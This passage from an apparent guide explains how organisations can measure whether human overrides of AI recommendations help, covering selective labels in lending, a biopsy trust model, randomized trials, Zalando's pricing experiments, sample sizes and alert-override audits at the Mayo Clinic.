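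The share of overrides that turn out right is more informative. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides of yes-or-no recommendations help when more than half are right. Otherwise, the required share changes. For the lender that earns 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 9,000 on a default, an officer who approves loans against the AI's advice has to be right more than 90% of the time. If 85% of those borrowers repay, the officer is usually right but loses the lender an average of 500 per loan. An officer who refuses loans that the AI would approve only has to be right more than 10% of the time.

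### Selective labels

The lender can't calculate that last figure from its own records, because it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome.

| AI recommends | Officer decides | What the lender finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the borrower repays |
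| Refuse | Approve (override) | Whether the borrower repays |
| Approve | Refuse (override) | Nothing |
| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing |

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. He could compare the AI's predictions with actual repayments where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more lenient, because those loans were never made. The bail study had the same gap, since a defendant in jail can't miss a court date.

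Suppose the AI recommends approving 700 applicants. Officers approve 600 of them, of whom 30 default, and refuse the other 100. If the AI had decided alone, between 30 and 130 borrowers would have defaulted, a rate of 4.3% to 18.6%, because any number of the 100 refused applicants might have defaulted. Ten times as many cases in the same proportions would not narrow the range of possible default rates.

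The 100 refused applicants may be riskier than approved applicants with the same income and credit history. For example, an officer may have refused someone because of an evasive interview answer that the data don't record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with decision-makers who see more than the algorithm does. Its method then gives only a range of possible answers, and an exact estimate requires assuming that the recorded data account for who was selected.

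### How a reviewer can fail to learn

Selective labels can also keep an experienced reviewer from ever finding out whether the AI is better. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows this with a mathematical model in which a doctor repeatedly decides whether to perform a biopsy, using their own impression and an AI's recommendation. The doctor is unsure whether the AI is better than they are, and updates their view of it only when a biopsy reveals the right answer.

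Suppose a better AI flags 90% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't, while a worse one flags 70% and 30%. The worse AI is three times as likely to flag a healthy patient, but the better one is only about 1.3 times as likely to flag a sick one. When judging which AI is in use, it therefore takes more than four correct flags to offset the evidence from one false alarm.

If the hospital has the better AI and 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, the AI flags 45 of them and 95 healthy patients. A doctor who follows it sees about two false alarms for every correct flag and loses trust in it. The AI was also right not to flag the other 855 healthy patients, but the doctor doesn't see this because they aren't biopsied. When trust falls low enough, the doctor relies on their own impression instead and biopsies some patients the AI would not have flagged. Many of them turn out to be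 healthy, which restores the doctor's trust. The doctor then follows the AI again, and the false alarms reduce trust once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the disease is rare enough, this cycle continues forever.

The doctor can make the opposite mistake when most patients are ill. If 800 of 1,000 have the disease, the worse AI correctly flags 560 and raises only 60 false alarms. Nobody biopsies the 240 ill patients it missed, so the doctor can become permanently convinced that this AI is the better one.

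In practice, some missed patients come back with symptoms, so real doctors get evidence that the theoretical model leaves out. But ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* points out that algorithm aversion isn't the only possible explanation for constant overrides. In the model, a doctor with no prejudice against the AI can still get stuck overriding it.

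The mathematics also implies that doctors who always decide on their own impression, and compare the AI's recommendation with the result afterwards, will eventually learn whether their impression or the AI is better. A hospital can arrange this by recording the AI's recommendations for a trial period without showing them to anyone, but patients get no benefit from the AI during that time.

### Ways to fill the gap

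**Random assignment.** If cases are assigned to reviewers at random, the lenient reviewers' results can be used to estimate the outcomes missing from the strict reviewers' cases, as in the bail study. A study can also randomize whether the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation, as Ben-Michael and colleagues propose in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Comparing decisions made with and without the recommendation works even though the refused applicants' outcomes are missing. Suppose a lender tries this with two groups of 1,000 applicants.

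| | Officers without AI | Officers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 650 |
| Defaulted | 60 | 50 |
| Repaid | 540 | 600 |

Because the groups were formed at random, they contain about the same number of applicants who would repay. Officers with the AI lent to 60 more of these applicants, so they wrongly refused about 60 fewer. They also made 10 fewer bad loans. The lender can conclude that the AI prevented about 70 mistakes without knowing how many good applicants the officers turned away in either group.

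The method assumes that a borrower's chance of repaying doesn't depend on how the lender reached its decision. It can't give an exact figure for the AI alone, because the AI would have approved some people whom both groups of officers refused. D'Amour explains that the two groups together still give a narrower range for the AI than either group would by itself.

**Letting some recommendations stand.** An organisation can block a random share of overrides and track the results, as the car-parts chain did in some of its stores. Suppose officers at the same lender refuse 2,000 applicants a year whom the AI would approve, and the lender grants 100 of these loans anyway. If 15 default, the lender loses 50,000 on them. That suggests the officers were right to refuse the other 1,900, which would have lost 950,000 at the same rate. But with only 100 loans, the true default rate could be as low as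 9%, just under the break-even rate of 10%.

This is acceptable only where a wrong decision does limited harm. Nobody should, just to collect data, jail a defendant the judge wants to release or withhold a drug the doctor considers necessary. Even an approved loan can hurt a borrower who can't repay it, so the lender should keep the test loans small.

**Planted errors and second reviews.** Planted errors leave no such gap, but they mainly test whether reviewers notice mistakes, not whether their private information is reliable, because an invented applicant has no supplier or neighbour to ask. When a decision never produces a clear outcome, a second person can judge the case a few weeks later without seeing the AI's recommendation or the original decision. The sample should include accepted recommendations as well as overrides, so the second reviewer can't assume every case was disputed.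 Agreement between the two reviewers is weaker evidence than an outcome, because colleagues may share a bad habit.

### Zalando's two experiments

The online fashion retailer Zalando blocked prices set by its managers on a large scale. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) describes how the company sets discounts. Each week, software forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 levels of discount. It then chooses the discount, up to 70%, that should earn the most profit within the company's limits. Category managers, who each follow one part of the market, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace this with a larger discount. They must choose one discount for all countries, while the software can set a different one for each. The managers' prices applied to about 7% of products on a given day and brought in 15% of revenue, but only 7% of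 profit.

The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the risk, Zalando included only the half of the managers' prices that its software predicted would do worst. Zalando blocked these prices for randomly chosen groups of similar products and allowed them for the other groups. The managers did not know about the experiment.

Blocking the managers' discounts raised prices by about a third. Revenue fell by 60%, and profit rose by 237%. Profit can rise while revenue falls when margins are thin. If a shop sells 100 shirts at €20 that cost it €19 each, its profit is €100. If it sells only 35 at €27, revenue falls by more than half, but profit rises to €280.

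The second experiment ran for 13 days on 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked every price set by a manager in the treatment group, good or bad. The table shows the effects on products for which managers had set a price. The last column is the 95% confidence interval for the change in profit.

| Managers' prices that Zalando blocked | Revenue | Profit | Margin of error for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
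| First experiment: predicted worst half | −60% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Second experiment: all | −38% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| Second experiment: predicted worse half | −21% | +11% | −9% to +30% |
| Second experiment: predicted better half | −51% | −32% | −54% to −11% |

Blocking all of the managers' price overrides had no detectable effect on profit, either for these products or across the whole range. The better half of their prices clearly raised profit, and the other half may have lowered it, so a company that looked only at the average effect might wrongly conclude that its managers' work made no difference.

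To separate the halves, the software forecasts the profit margin at each price a manager proposes and at the price it recommends, then ranks the proposals by the difference. Zalando could accept proposals above a cut-off and block the rest. Huelden and colleagues point out that this needs no new technology, since the company already had the forecasts.

The 237% figure overstates the case for blocking the lower half of the managers' prices. The first experiment studied these prices, but when the second experiment blocked them, the effect was much smaller and could be due to chance. The managers' discounts were larger in the first experiment, which may explain part of the difference. The 237% is also relative to a small amount, because losses on some products partly cancelled out profits on others.

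Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Managers sometimes cut a price because they expect a style to go out of fashion and leave the company with unsold stock. The experiments measured the profit given up on each sale but not what the leftover clothes would sell for months later.

The ranking may also block an override from a manager who has correctly seen that a trend is ending, because it relies on a forecast that lacks the manager's private information. A company that uses such a filter should let a random sample of the low-ranked overrides through to check that they still do badly. It should also give managers a way to submit the fact behind a proposed override.

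### How many overrides it takes

A team with a few dozen overrides can conclude much less than Zalando, which had hundreds of thousands of products. If 33 of 60 overrides prove right, the share is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 68%, so the overrides could be doing harm or a good deal of good. If the share stayed at 55%, the team would need about 380 overrides before the lower end of the interval passed 50%.

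Even a sample of 380 has only about a 50% chance of giving a clear result if the true share is 55%, because the observed share will fall below 55% about half the time. The last column of the table gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance.

| True share of overrides that are right | Overrides needed if the sample matches it exactly | Overrides needed for an 80% chance of a clear result |
|---|---|---|
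| 55% | 380 | 780 |
| 60% | 93 | 194 |
| 70% | 21 | 47 |

A reviewer who makes five overrides a week needs about a year and a half to reach 380. Selective labels make the wait longer. If half of a lender's overrides are refusals, only the other half will ever show whether the borrower repaid. The overrides must also be reasonably independent. If 30 of the 60 rest on the same rumour about a local factory, those 30 will mostly be right or wrong together, so they provide little more evidence than a single override.

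### Effects that change with use

A careful measurement can go out of date because people change how they use an AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects. Suppose that doctors who have never used an AI are right 80% of the time:

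- **Immediate effect:** on the first day with the AI they are right 85% of the time, a gain of 5 points.
- **Habituation effect:** after six months of use they are right 82% of the time, 3 points less than on the first day.
- **Global effect:** the total gain after six months is 2 points.
- **Skilling effect:** if the hospital then removes the AI, they are right 77% of the time, 3 points below doctors who never had it.

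A one-day trial would measure only the 5 points. Many longer trials randomize, patient by patient, whether the doctor sees the AI's advice. Every doctor then uses the AI about half the time and never gets as used to it as they would in normal work. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's examples, doctors become more likely to agree with the AI as they use it more. If the AI is right 90% of the time and constant use makes agreement 10 percentage points more likely, a long trial of this kind understates the gain in accuracy by 4 points. If doctors instead grow tired of the AI's mistakes and start to ignore it, the trial overstates the gain.

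Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning people instead of cases. Some reviewers always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop using it on staggered dates. In any week, comparing reviewers who have just started with those who have never had the AI gives the immediate effect, and comparing those who have just stopped with that same group gives the skilling effect.

The staggered design needs many reviewers. In simulations where reviewers increasingly agreed with the AI, it estimated the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment only with at least 175 reviewers when their behaviour changed strongly, and with more than 3,600 when it changed weakly. A small organisation can give the AI to half its reviewers for the whole period, which measures the global effect but not the other three. The method also assumes that the AI stays the same throughout, so it doesn't fit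 a language model that adapts to its user.

### Acting on the results

When many overrides share a reason, the organisation should fix the system. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The alert with the most overrides, almost 300,000 in six months, was a reminder to verify a new patient's medicines. It appeared when a physician opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished with it, so the physician could do little except dismiss the alert.

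Overrides of another alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. The technical team found no fault in its logic, but the hospital had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time, and the alert no longer suited how staff worked. These alerts were reminders, not AI predictions, but a reviewer's log can reveal an outdated model in the same way. Removing the alert isn't always the remedy, since four of the eight most overridden alerts with stable trends existed mainly because of regulation.

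At Zalando, managers set a single discount for all countries, which is a similar shared cause. Letting them set discounts by country might improve their prices more than blocking their overrides would.

Good results are a reason to give reviewers more discretion, preferably for the kind of case in which they did well. If 45 of a reviewer's 60 overrides were right, their true success rate is probably between 64% and 86%, which is clear enough to act on. But an organisation that compares many reviewers will find some who were just lucky. If 20 reviewers each have a 50% chance of being right on any override, the best will typically be right in about 37 of 60. The organisation should therefore check whether a high scorer also does well on the next batch before changing anyone's authority.

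If overrides mostly add errors, the organisation can withdraw the power to override. For example, if only 150 of 400 overrides were right, the true share is very unlikely to be above 43%, so more data is very unlikely to show that most overrides are right. A less drastic step is to accept overrides only when the reviewer cites a checkable fact, or only in the direction that has worked, such as downward changes to sales forecasts. Before withdrawing review altogether, the organisation has to check that the law doesn't require review and that reviewers aren't preventing disasters too rare to show up in 400 cases. It should also keep appeals and check a random sample of decisions, because the model may stop outperforming reviewers when the market changes.
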